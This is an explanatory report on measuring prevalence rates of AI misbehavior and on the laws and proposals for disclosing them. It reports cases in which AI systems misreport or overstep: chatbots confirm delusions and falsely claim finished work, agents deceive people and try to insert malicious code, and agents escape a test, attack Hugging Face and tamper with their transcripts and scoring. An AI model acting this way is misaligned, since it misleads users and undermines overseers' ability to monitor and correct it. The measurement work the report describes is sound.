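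### Anthropic's study of distorted beliefs, values and actions

Sharma and colleagues asked how often a conversation with Claude could distort a person's value judgments, actions or beliefs about reality. They called this "disempowerment potential". Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, including Sharma, who did all the experimental analysis.

The sample was 1.5 million conversations from the consumer version of Claude between December 12 and 19, 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those with malicious users. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each type of distortion. It also checked for signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had written for them.

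| Type of distortion | What counts as severe | Severe, as a share of conversations | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a delusion or gives made-up information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to Claude | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | The user leaves many decisions to Claude in different areas of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

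In one group of severe cases, Claude told users that ordinary events such as technical glitches proved a conspiracy against them, with replies like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In another group, users asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner and sent its suggestions word for word.

Sharma and colleagues calculated that, at the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. They expected rates to differ between companies, so the figure illustrates scale and is not an estimate for ChatGPT.

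Moderate cases were much more common. The authors analyzed 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, 7,883 for value judgments and 13,172 for actions. If these all came from the sample of 1.5 million, they made up at least about 0.5%, 0.5% and 0.9% of it. Belief distortion was the most common type among severe cases, but action distortion was the most common when moderate cases were included.

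Only the severe rating for beliefs mainly describes what Claude did. The ratings for value judgments and actions depend heavily on what the user did. Someone who asks Claude to plan their whole week may be happy with the result, and the authors accept that relying on advice isn't harmful in itself. The severe rate for beliefs, 0.076%, is therefore the study's best candidate for a rate of AI misbehavior, while the other two rates are more like OpenAI's estimates of users in distress.

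Counting signs of actual distortion probably understates how often it occurs. Claude Opus could find regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation. The count would miss a person who sent a hurtful message and never returned to the conversation, as well as someone who still believed a false theory and showed no sign of acting on it.

### How far to trust Claude's ratings

Over 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of the human ratings, but this is a weak test for the rarest level, severe. On a four-level scale, a classifier that rated every conversation mild would be within one level of every human rating except severe. If humans rated fewer than 5% of the test conversations severe, that classifier would also exceed 95% without finding any of them. The share of human "severe" ratings that Opus matched exactly would be much more informative for a rate like 0.076%.

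Screening probably lowered the estimate slightly. It kept almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs. If it missed severe cases at the same rate, correcting for this would raise the estimate from 0.076% to about 0.084%.

A more basic concern is that Claude Opus was judging conversations with other Claude models, mostly Claude Sonnet 4.5. If both models mistake flattery for support, Opus will rate a flattering answer as harmless. The paper describes its classifiers as imperfect and warns against treating the rates as precise. One classifier, meant to find users who treated Claude as their master, also flagged users who made Claude call them "Master".

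Rates also differ widely by topic, which the average across all conversations doesn't show. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one type of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Software development made up about 40% of use. If that share of use doubled in volume and nothing else changed, the average rate could fall by up to 29%, even though the risk in conversations about relationships would stay the same.

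### The rise during 2025

The study also found that disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The result comes from a different sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers could not measure a random sample from 2024.

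People who rate a conversation may not be typical, and their reasons for rating can change. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, of which 50 have disempowerment potential and 400 are complaints about bad code. If a better model cuts the complaints to 150, the same 50 conversations make up 6.7% of the ratings instead of 5%. The authors consider this kind of shift a possible explanation, along with users becoming more willing to discuss personal problems.

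The rise began around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it built up over several months, so the new models are unlikely to explain all of it. A change in topics doesn't fully explain it either, because the rates also rose within the riskiest topics. There is decent evidence that something changed in the rated conversations, but only weak evidence that Claude itself became worse.

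Conversations with moderate or severe potential also got a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users had adopted false beliefs. Conversations in which people regretted their actions scored lower. A company that relied on complaints would therefore miss many cases in which its AI system had misled someone. This is a strong argument for labeling a random sample, as Meta does, instead of waiting for user reports.

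Sharma and colleagues published their classification prompts so that other developers could run the same measurement. Outsiders can examine the definitions but can't relabel the conversations, which remain private. The main rates cover one week, and the paper sets no schedule for repeating them. Because Anthropic deletes old conversations, it can't go back later to measure a period it missed.

The study also leaves out much of what people worry about in AI agents. It excludes business customers and the technical work that the screening removed. It also did not measure whether Claude had deleted files without permission or lied about finishing a task, so its low rates are not evidence about how common those failures are.

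### What developers have not published

For its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), the nonprofit Partnership on AI reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to see what 13 organizations disclose about the effects of their models. It found that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI and how AI might affect jobs, but still doesn't know the prevalence of harms, serious incidents or broader effects on society.

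This judgment is fair even given the figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's deception rate does not measure how many users acted on a false answer, and its mental health figures do not measure how many people received a bad answer. Anthropic's figures for signs of actual distortion come closest to a rate of harm, but they cover one service for one week.

Developers report AI-generated or uploaded child sexual abuse material, but Partnership on AI found that the prevalence of other misuse remains unknown. Some developers also report security incidents voluntarily, but often overlook broader harms to users and society. Partnership on AI rated progress on reporting incidents and policy violations as moderate among the leading organizations and limited among the rest. Its summary rates the rest of the field's sharing of usage information as "limited" in one table and "moderate" in another.

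Partnership on AI concluded that companies that host their own models can track how people use them without compromising privacy. OpenAI's and Anthropic's methods support this, since both companies removed or summarized personal details before anyone saw the results. A developer that releases a model for others to run on their own computers usually has no traffic to sample.

The review also found that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly direct companies to share information privately. Regulators may therefore learn rates that users and independent researchers never see.

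## Proposals and laws for reporting by AI developers

OpenAI and Anthropic published their rates by choice and could stop at any time. Several researchers, including a former OpenAI employee, want AI developers to report regularly, as social media companies do. The laws passed so far mostly require notices of serious incidents and written risk assessments.

### Three proposals based on social media reports

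In a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that companies offering generative AI should publish transparency reports. A company would define each category of harmful output, explain how it detects cases and report how often they occurred. It would also assess how well its safety filters and enforcement against users worked.

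Narayanan and Kapoor wanted the reports to cover people who use AI to hurt others, people who rely on wrong medical, legal or financial answers, and harmful content that nobody requested. Their example of the last was the app Lensa, which produced nude images of women who had uploaded ordinary selfies. These categories overlap only partly with AI misbehavior. A chatbot may give an outdated answer about divorce law without deceiving anyone, and an agent that deletes files without permission misbehaves but produces no harmful content.

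The essay argues that reporting is affordable because a company needs to analyze only a small sample of its traffic. A small sample is enough for common failures. If 5% of answers to legal questions are wrong, experts could check a random sample of 2,000 answers and estimate the error rate at about 4% to 6%. But if one conversation in 100,000 defames a living person, a random sample of 2,000 would almost certainly contain no cases. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest using AI to find conversations about living people and having humans judge those. That would help a great deal, although the company would also have to sample the conversations the AI did not select to learn what it missed.

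They expected companies to object to the cost, the risk of revealing business secrets, and the legal and reputational risk of publishing bad results. The lawsuits over Meta's prevalence figures make the legal objection look stronger. However, the states mainly objected to what Meta had kept private, so publishing less would not necessarily protect a developer.

Bommasani and colleagues, whose co-authors include Narayanan and Kapoor, turned the idea into a fuller design in 2024. They took three of their six principles from things that platform reports do well and three from things that they generally do badly:

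| Principle | What platform reports do | What AI developers would do |
|---|---|---|
| Centralization | Put the information in one predictable place | Publish one report, and distribute it wherever people get the model |
| Structure | Use set sections that answer specific questions | Organize the report by how they built the model, what it can do and how people use it |
| Context | The best reports explain terms such as "user" | Explain what each entry means |
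| Independent specification | Let each platform choose what to disclose, so it can favor flattering topics | Report on a list that someone else wrote |
| Standardization | Use different measures, so readers can't compare platforms | Report on the same items as every other developer |
| Clear methods | Often omit how the platform calculated a statistic | State the method and its assumptions |

Their design lists 100 items, taken from an index that Bommasani and several of the same co-authors had used to score ten major developers in 2023. The average score was 37 out of 100, and on 18 of the items no developer disclosed enough to earn a point. Under the proposed design, a developer could decline to provide an item, but it would have to leave the entry visible and should ideally explain why.

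One item is the frequency of usage policy violations, which Bommasani and colleagues suggest estimating by having people review a random sample, as social media companies do. This is the closest their design comes to a prevalence figure, but a usage policy mostly governs what users do. If someone asks a chatbot for malware and it refuses, the user has broken the policy even though the AI behaved as intended. A developer could therefore report every item accurately without disclosing how often its model lied to users.

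Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team in 2021, made a narrower proposal in a *New York Times* essay in October 2025, the day after OpenAI published its estimates of users in distress. In the version that appeared in DT Next's *Moral hazard*, he calls on OpenAI to report on mental health risks regularly, perhaps every quarter. He notes that OpenAI gave no earlier figures for comparison, so readers could not tell whether the situation had improved. A fixed schedule would also make it harder for a company to skip reporting in a quarter with bad results. Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, quotes Adler's earlier warning that companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them.

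Adler's essay doesn't specify what OpenAI should count. Repeating the October figures would track how many users were in distress, but OpenAI would also have to publish ChatGPT's rate of bad answers to show how well it responded to them.

Quarterly figures could also hide short-lived faults. In spring 2025 OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o four days after releasing it. If an update made bad answers ten times as common for four days, the quarterly average would rise by about 40%. If it only doubled the rate of bad answers, the average would rise by about 4%, which readers might dismiss as noise. A developer could avoid this by publishing a separate rate for each version of its model.

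### The case for risk reports

Some advocates of transparency want developers to disclose their evidence about danger, whether or not it includes a rate. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* reports that experts most often request detailed test results, projections of future risk, and either whistleblower protection or outside audits. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, proposes a document that would combine much of this evidence.

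Greenblatt's risk report would compile everything significant that a company knows about its current and near-future risk of catastrophe. It would describe cases of misaligned behavior, security breaches and mistakes that could become dangerous if uncorrected. It would also include interviews with employees and record where the evidence was too weak to rule out a risk. Outside experts without financial ties to the company would review the report, check what the company had redacted and say whether the redactions hid important evidence.

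Greenblatt's argument is about safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and he doesn't discuss rates. He expects employees who have to write a safety case to look for reasons to call the model safe, particularly if the company would release it anyway. He also considers the objection that developers should bear the burden of proof, since the public may conclude that companies should go ahead if it hears only that there is no compelling evidence of danger. He agrees about the burden of proof but doubts that a poor safety case would make anyone stop a release.

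The same reasoning can also be used to argue against relying on rates. Suppose a developer checks a million agent runs and finds no attempts to escape its control. The 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is about three attempts per million runs, which would still allow 3,000 attempts in a billion runs. One successful attempt might be a catastrophe, and the next model could behave differently from the one sampled. An engineer's account of a near miss may be better evidence about such a risk than any rate.

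But a risk report can leave readers with nothing to compare from year to year. Greenblatt would accept one that made no specific claim about the level of risk, and the risk assessments under the EU's Digital Services Act show how hard it can be to judge a company's progress from descriptions alone. Risk reports and prevalence figures are compatible, since a report containing all the significant evidence would have to include how often a developer's agents exceeded their authority if the developer had measured it.

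### What US state laws require

These are the main duties in the US and EU laws. The last column shows who receives the information first.

| Law | What the developer must provide | Type | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Notice of a critical safety incident, usually within 15 days | Incident notice | State |
| California SB 53 | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments for new models | Risk assessment | Public |
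| California SB 53 | Summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months | Risk assessment | State |
| California SB 243 | Yearly number of crisis referrals | Count | State, which posts it online |
| New York RAISE Act | Notice of a critical safety incident within 72 hours | Incident notice | State |
| New York RAISE Act | Summaries of risk from internal use | Risk assessment | State |
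| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audits | Audit | |
| EU AI Act | Notice of serious incidents | Incident notice | EU and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU code of practice | Report on each model's risks and safeguards | Risk assessment | EU |

None of the California, New York or EU duties requires a rate of AI misbehavior.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest duties apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers must publish a "transparency report" when they release a model, not at regular intervals. The report must list details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. It does not have to include any data from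 real use.

Most AI misbehavior falls well below the law's threshold for an incident notice. A critical safety incident is one of four events:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

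The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. An agent that wiped one company's database would normally not qualify, nor would a chatbot that lied to a user about finishing a task. The fourth event comes closest to AI misbehavior, but it covers deceiving the developer, not users.

From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information on the incidents it has reviewed. Even if the report includes a count, readers will not be able to attribute incidents to particular developers or calculate a rate per agent run. The original notices are exempt from California's public records law.

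SB 53 could still affect the rates that developers choose to publish. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation for large developers. A false claim that agents almost never escape their developer's control could break this rule, unless the claim was reasonable and made in good faith. The rule probably doesn't cover a misleading rate of flattery, because flattery has little to do with catastrophe as the law defines it.

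California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) is the only one of these laws known to require companies to report a number from real use. It covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. From July 2027, their operators must report how many times in the previous calendar year they referred a user to a crisis service such as a suicide hotline.

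A count of referrals is a poor measure of how well a chatbot handles a crisis. Suppose one chatbot refers users to a hotline in 9,000 of the 10,000 conversations in which they express suicidal thoughts, and a more widely used chatbot does so in 20,000 of 100,000. The second operator would report more than twice as many referrals, although its chatbot failed to make one in 80% of cases, compared with 10% for the first. The law also limits the report to the referral count and descriptions of the operator's safety protocols, so an operator that wanted to disclose the number of conversations in which users expressed suicidal thoughts would have to publish it elsewhere.

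An earlier version of the bill came closer to measuring AI misbehavior. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* (2025), the July draft required operators to report how often they had detected suicidal thoughts in users and how often a chatbot had itself brought up suicide. It also required regular independent audits with a public summary. Trade groups including TechNet opposed that version, and the final law requires neither the counts nor the audits. Operators must still use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but need not report the results.

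New York's RAISE Act largely follows SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. An incident report must give the date, explain why the event qualifies, describe it briefly and say whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. Such a report can alert officials to an emergency, but it does not have to include how often similar failures occur. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final law dropped the outside audits in earlier drafts.

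Illinois' SB 315 includes yearly audits, which could make developers' claims more reliable but would not by themselves produce a rate of AI misbehavior. EY could test Meta's prevalence calculations because Meta had already chosen to measure prevalence. An auditor who only checks whether a developer followed its safety plan would have no such figure to test unless the plan required one.

### The EU's AI rules and the status of ChatGPT

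The EU AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk, and must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The law presumes systemic risk in any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Serious incidents include deaths, major disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights, so the definition is broader than California's.

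The accompanying code of practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the law. Signatories agree to give the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards, and to send a first notice of a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. They also agree to monitor their models after release. The code's suggested methods include collecting user feedback and analyzing logs in ways that protect privacy. A developer could use those logs to estimate how often its model misbehaves, but the code does not require developers to make or publish such an estimate.

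In 2023 Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that none of the roughly dozen transparency measures for AI models in the draft AI Act concerned how people use them. In early 2024 Bommasani and colleagues compared six government policies with their list of 100 items. The negotiated AI Act matched 30 items, more than any other policy, but it didn't require developers to report a misbehavior rate.

ChatGPT might also come under the strictest part of the Digital Services Act. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold of 45 million. But the strictest duties apply only after the Commission designates a service. At the start of 2026, it was still assessing whether to designate ChatGPT.

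Designation would not force OpenAI to publish a rate, because the DSA doesn't require even Facebook to publish one. Its most useful effect would probably be to let vetted researchers request internal data. A researcher could ask for a sample of ChatGPT's search answers and check how often they misrepresented their sources. But if the designation covered only the search feature, OpenAI could argue that researchers had no right to data from ordinary conversations and agent runs.

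### The constitutional obstacle in the United States

A US law that required AI developers to disclose misbehavior rates would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak. The most relevant precedent concerns AB 587, a 2022 California law that required large social media companies to send the state a report for publication twice a year.

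Companies had to state whether and how their rules defined hate speech or racism, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. They also had to explain how they enforced those rules. For each category, they had to give statistics, including how many posts they had flagged and acted on and how many times users had viewed the posts they acted on. The law did not require total views or an estimate of the violations a company had missed, so nobody could calculate prevalence from the reports.

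X Corp., the owner of X, sued in 2023. The trial judge refused to block the law, relying on a 1985 Supreme Court decision that gives states more freedom to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a company's services. In September 2024, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit reversed the judge's ruling in *X Corp. v. Bonta*. It held that the disputed parts of the reports were not commercial speech, because the law required a company to reveal its opinions on controversial topics, such as what counts as hate speech. The court therefore applied the strictest constitutional test and found that the law probably failed it, since the state could have informed consumers in less intrusive ways.

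The appeals court ruled only on whether to block those parts of the law while the case continued. The case settled in February 2025. California accepted a judgment that the disputed requirements violated the First Amendment, agreed not to enforce them and paid about $345,000 of X's legal costs. Companies still have to publish their terms of service and submit them to the state.

California would have a better argument for requiring a developer to report on its own model than it had for AB 587, which made companies take a position on other people's speech. The rate at which agents delete files without permission describes how a product performs, like a defect rate for brakes, and a company can report it without revealing a political opinion. Bommasani and colleagues note that the Supreme Court has used several standards for compelled disclosure, all of which require the government to show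 that the disclosure duty is suitably tailored to an important enough goal.

Developers could reasonably reply that deciding whether an answer is politically biased or hateful involves the same disputed judgments as AB 587. Even labels that seem technical can depend on opinion, since the clinicians who reviewed ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI often disagreed. Developers could also argue that a model's answers are protected speech. A federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI in 2025, but the question remains unsettled.

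No court is known to have ruled on a law requiring AI developers to disclose a rate of misbehavior. Such a law would probably be safest from legal challenge if it covered conduct that an auditor can check against a record, such as an agent using a password without permission. The Ninth Circuit suggested that a state might be able to require a platform to disclose a sample of removed posts without explaining why it removed them. An AI developer could not publish private conversations this way, but a law might require it to give an auditor a random sample to label, with personal details removed.

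## Whether a prevalence rate can be defined for AI misbehavior

Every rate described so far requires someone to define what counts, choose a denominator, and draw and label a sample. Readers have more reason to trust the result if someone else can check it.

| Figure | Who writes the definition | Denominator | Who draws the sample | Who labels it | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's prevalence | Meta | Content views | Meta | Meta's reviewers (the role of AI is unclear) | EY tested the calculations for one quarter; no outsider is known to have checked the labels |
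| Instagram's 2021 survey | Instagram, through its questions | Surveyed users | Instagram | The users themselves | States obtained the results for their lawsuits |
| Twitter's spam estimate | Twitter | Monetizable daily active users | Twitter | Twitter's reviewers | Musk's experts, under a court order |
| DSA transparency reports | Platforms, within EU categories | None for most figures | Nobody, since most figures are counts | Platforms' moderators and software | Auditors, regulators and anyone who uses the DSA database |
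| Science Feedback's misinformation rate | Science Feedback | Views of posts on selected topics | Science Feedback, except on LinkedIn | Fact-checkers | Researchers who can repeat the searches |
| OpenAI's deception rate | OpenAI | Responses | OpenAI | An automated monitor | Nobody outside OpenAI |
| Anthropic's rate of distorted beliefs | Sharma and colleagues | Conversations | Sharma and colleagues | Claude | Outsiders can read the definitions but not the conversations |

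The companies mostly decide how their own figures are produced. Outsiders could examine them more closely when a company invited them, as Meta invited EY, or when a court ordered it, as in Musk's case. Science Feedback was independent of the platforms, but it had to build most of its samples from keyword searches.

The denominators differ too much to rank the services by these rates. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rates are closest to Meta's prevalence figure because all three come from samples of activity on each service, including cases nobody reported.

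### Who defines misbehavior

An AI developer writes the rules for its model and can change them with each release. If it allowed its agent to use any password found in a customer's files, its misbehavior rate would fall, just as a platform's prevalence falls when the platform drops a rule.

Developers have less control over the other half of the definition, which is breaking the user's instructions. If a user tells an agent to leave a folder alone and the agent deletes it, the developer can't erase that instruction by rewriting its own rules. But users rarely spell out everything they don't want. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents had tried to deceive real people during a hacking test. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute had not told the agents to avoid such tactics, because it had not been clear that models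 with alignment training needed to be told. AISI reasonably counted the behavior as unsanctioned, but a labeler who looked only for broken instructions might not have counted it.

A developer that changes its definition can label the same sample under both the old and new versions, as Meta could have done in 2025. This is much cheaper for AI developers because a model does most of the labeling. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI recalculated GPT-5's scores on a set of difficult prompts after changing its automated graders. To do this with real conversations, a developer would have to keep the old sample.

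New models can also misbehave in ways that nobody has listed. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. A rate for a fixed list of behaviors would not have included this, so Williams and colleagues also looked for new types of misbehavior. They calculated that, in about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, they would probably have noticed any new type with a rate of 0.003% or more. This assumes that their audit would catch every type that appeared at least ten times. The evidence for that is weak because they had only one known case to test it on.

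### Messages, conversations, users and agent runs

AISI's report shows how much a prevalence rate for agents depends on the denominator. AISI ran its hacking challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it, but a human maintainer rejected the code.

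| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

Someone could accurately report 19 actions, 16 actions per 100 runs, or misbehavior in 8% of runs. The count of actions is the least useful because one agent took most of them in a single sustained effort, and AISI warned that they were not separate incidents. The 8% figure is better, but it depends on the mix of models. If AISI had used only Mythos 5, at its rate of 21%, about 26 runs would have been affected instead of 10. The runs were also not fully independent, since one agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used.

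None of these numbers is a prevalence rate for real use. AISI had turned off the developers' filters against hacking and given the agents open internet access. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible to complete without going beyond its intended scope. AISI said it could not yet estimate how likely such behavior was elsewhere.

For chatbots, the main choices are responses, conversations and users. In an invented week, a chatbot with a million users falsely claims to have finished a task 50,000 times:

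| Denominator | Total | Number with a false claim | Rate | What could lower the rate without better behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 50 million | 50,000 | 0.1% | The chatbot splits its answers into more messages |
| Conversations | 5 million | 30,000 | 0.6% | People start a new conversation for each question |
| Users | 1 million | 20,000 | 2% | Many people join who rarely use it |

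Whether a rate counts claims or responses can change which model looks better. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* puts the share of incorrect claims slightly lower for o3 (12.7%) than for GPT-4o (12.9%). But 22.0% of o3's responses contained at least one major error, compared with 20.6% of GPT-4o's. This may be partly because o3 made more claims per response, about 8.8 compared with 7.8, and so had more chances to get one wrong.

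Agent runs have a similar problem because they vary so much in length. Suppose an agent exceeds its authority once in every 1,000 hours of work. It would do so in 0.1% of one-hour runs but about 2% of 20-hour runs. As customers give agents longer tasks, the rate per run will rise even if the agents behave no worse. Developers could therefore publish separate rates for short and long runs.

A customer may also want to know how often the agent misbehaves when it has the chance. If one run in 100 exposes a password and the agent misuses it in 5% of those runs, the rate across all runs is 0.05%. The 5% figure is more relevant to a company that plans to store passwords where the agent can read them.

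Runs are probably the best main denominator for misbehavior with tools, because a run usually corresponds to a task that somebody assigned. Responses work better for chat. A share of users would be a useful second figure for both.

### How large a sample a rare behavior needs

Estimating a rate of 0.01% to within a fifth of its value takes about 960,000 independent samples. For a rate p and a relative margin r, the number of samples needed for a 95% range is:

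n = (1.96 ÷ r)² × (1 − p) ÷ p

With r = 0.2, the first factor is about 96, and with p = 0.0001 the rest comes to 9,999. The sample would contain about 96 cases of misbehavior, and chance would usually move that number by no more than 19 in either direction. For any rare behavior, the developer needs a sample large enough to contain about 96 cases:

| True rate | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9,500 |
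| 0.1% | 96,000 |
| 0.01% | 960,000 |
| 0.001% | 9.6 million |

Developers can already collect enough responses to reach some of these sample sizes. Williams and colleagues estimated that GPT-5.4 claimed to have completed work it had not done in 259 of every 100,000 responses. About 37,000 samples would be enough to measure a rate that high. They estimated the rate of unsafe assistance with self-harm or suicide at 3.7 per 100,000, which would require about 2.6 million samples.

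Measuring improvement takes even more samples. If a new model cut a rate of 0.01% by a fifth, a developer with 1.7 million samples from each model would detect the difference only about half the time. Rates also change for reasons unrelated to the model. In OpenAI's data, the rate of the typical behavior varied more from week to week under the same model than between one model and the next, although updates to the system's instructions may explain some of the weekly variation.

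The samples must also be independent. If a developer labels ten responses from each of 96,000 conversations, it has 960,000 labels, but a model that lies once in a conversation may keep defending the lie in later responses. At the extreme, where all ten responses are bad or none are, the labels provide only as much information as 96,000 independent samples, and the margin of error grows from 20% to more than 60%. Sampling one response per conversation avoids this.

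A developer could label fewer conversations if it sampled risky ones more heavily and weighted the results, as Meta does. Williams and colleagues suggest this for severe failures, since a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a random sample of one million. But the developer has to know which conversations are risky, and a new kind of failure may occur in ones that look safe.

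### Conversations the developer cannot sample

OpenAI based its rates only on data from users who let the company use their conversations to improve its models. It also left out temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, business customers on its Enterprise plan, developers who build on its models, and users of its coding agent, Codex. These limits are reasonable on privacy and practical grounds, but they exclude much of the work in which an agent could do damage.

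Some business customers use AI systems on terms that forbid the developer from keeping their data. If the contract allows it, the developer could still run a monitor while the system is working and save only the totals. This would produce a rate, but nobody could check the monitor's labels afterward.

A prevalence rate is even harder to define for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer never sees most of the conversations, and users can retrain the model until it behaves little like the original. Companies that host such models for customers could publish rates for their own services. For everyone else, the best substitute is to give the model old public conversations and label its new answers.

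Sheahan and Carroll tested this substitute with WildChat, a collection of a million conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Their estimates for OpenAI's models were typically off by a factor of about three, which is close enough to tell a common failure from a rare one. But for the six behaviors most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest, so a public collection of chats is a poor basis for estimating how agents behave.

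### Labels from a model, and what a transcript leaves out

Producing 960,000 labels at one minute each would take a person eight years of full-time work, so a model has to do most of the labeling. But if the true rate is 0.01%, wrongly flagging one harmless sample in 10,000 would roughly double the measured rate, so people should at least confirm the flagged cases. Checking 1,000 flagged chat responses at a minute each would take about two working days.

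Agents' transcripts are much longer than chat responses, which makes them harder to review. The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI systems, had this problem when it investigated an attack in July 2026. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents had broken out of the limits of a hacking test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers about 1,300 transcripts, and its investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. A strict automated search found that at least 20% of the agents under investigation were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts. Looser criteria, which also covered some other ways to tamper with the scoring, gave about 50%.

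A developer's own model may also be too lenient when judging that developer's other models. Sheahan and Carroll used an OpenAI model to judge answers from 15 models built by four developers, and acknowledged a risk that it was "marking its own homework". When they replaced the judge with o3, only five of the 105 pairs of models changed order. This is weak evidence against bias because o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share the same bias. Using a competitor's model as the judge, with people checking its judgments, would be a better test.

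Outside auditors would need the model's written reasoning to assign some labels. When Sheahan and Carroll withheld that reasoning from the judge, the typical error for misaligned behavior rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for answers that hid the model's uncertainty roughly tripled.

Even a complete transcript can be an inaccurate record of what an agent did. METR found altered records of the agent's actions in at least 96 of the transcripts it examined, or about 7%. These alterations were small tests, but METR could not rule out larger ones, and its automated search missed some cases. Other harm happens outside the transcript, such as when a user follows bad advice a week later. Developers can catch some hidden misbehavior by comparing an agent's transcript with records the agent cannot change, such as the logs of the database it worked on.

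### When an average misleads

The agents in OpenAI's test were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly took part, although they realized it was outside their task.

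The attack can look common or extremely rare depending on the rate's denominator. The 700 attackers were 58% of the agents that communicated, but at most a few percent of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched in the experiments. If OpenAI's agents had completed a billion runs that quarter, the attackers would have made up 0.00007% of them, and a random sample of 960,000 runs would have had about a 50% chance of including none. A rate based on real-use traffic would have excluded the attack because it happened during a test.

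The usual 95% range, roughly 55% to 61%, would also be far too narrow, because it is calculated as if the 1,200 agents had acted independently. They had persuaded and helped one another, so their misbehavior was closer to one event than to 700 separate ones. In the next group of 1,200, all of the agents might misbehave, or none of them.

Correlated failures matter even when the long-run average is low. Suppose two systems each complete a million runs a day. The first fails in 100 runs every day. The second has no failures for 99 days, then fails in 10,000 runs on the hundredth. Over the 100 days, both have a failure rate of 0.01%, but a support team that can handle 100 failures a day could not handle 10,000, and the agents in those 10,000 runs might also work together. Copies of one model are likely to fail together because they share the same training and often get the same update on the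 same day.

A single prevalence rate also hides differences in severity. A fault that costs a user $1 in one run out of 100 costs an average of one cent per run. A fault that causes $1 billion of damage in one run out of a million costs an average of $1,000 per run. A combined rate would almost entirely reflect the $1 fault. Developers could publish separate rates by severity and report the worst day or week alongside the average, but even one case of the billion-dollar fault would need its own explanation.

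### What AI developers can do that platforms cannot

One advantage AI developers have over Meta is that their logs, where they keep them, usually contain the context that Meta's reviewers often lack. Someone who labels an agent's run can read the user's instructions, the agent's reasoning and each action it took, as long as the records are genuine.

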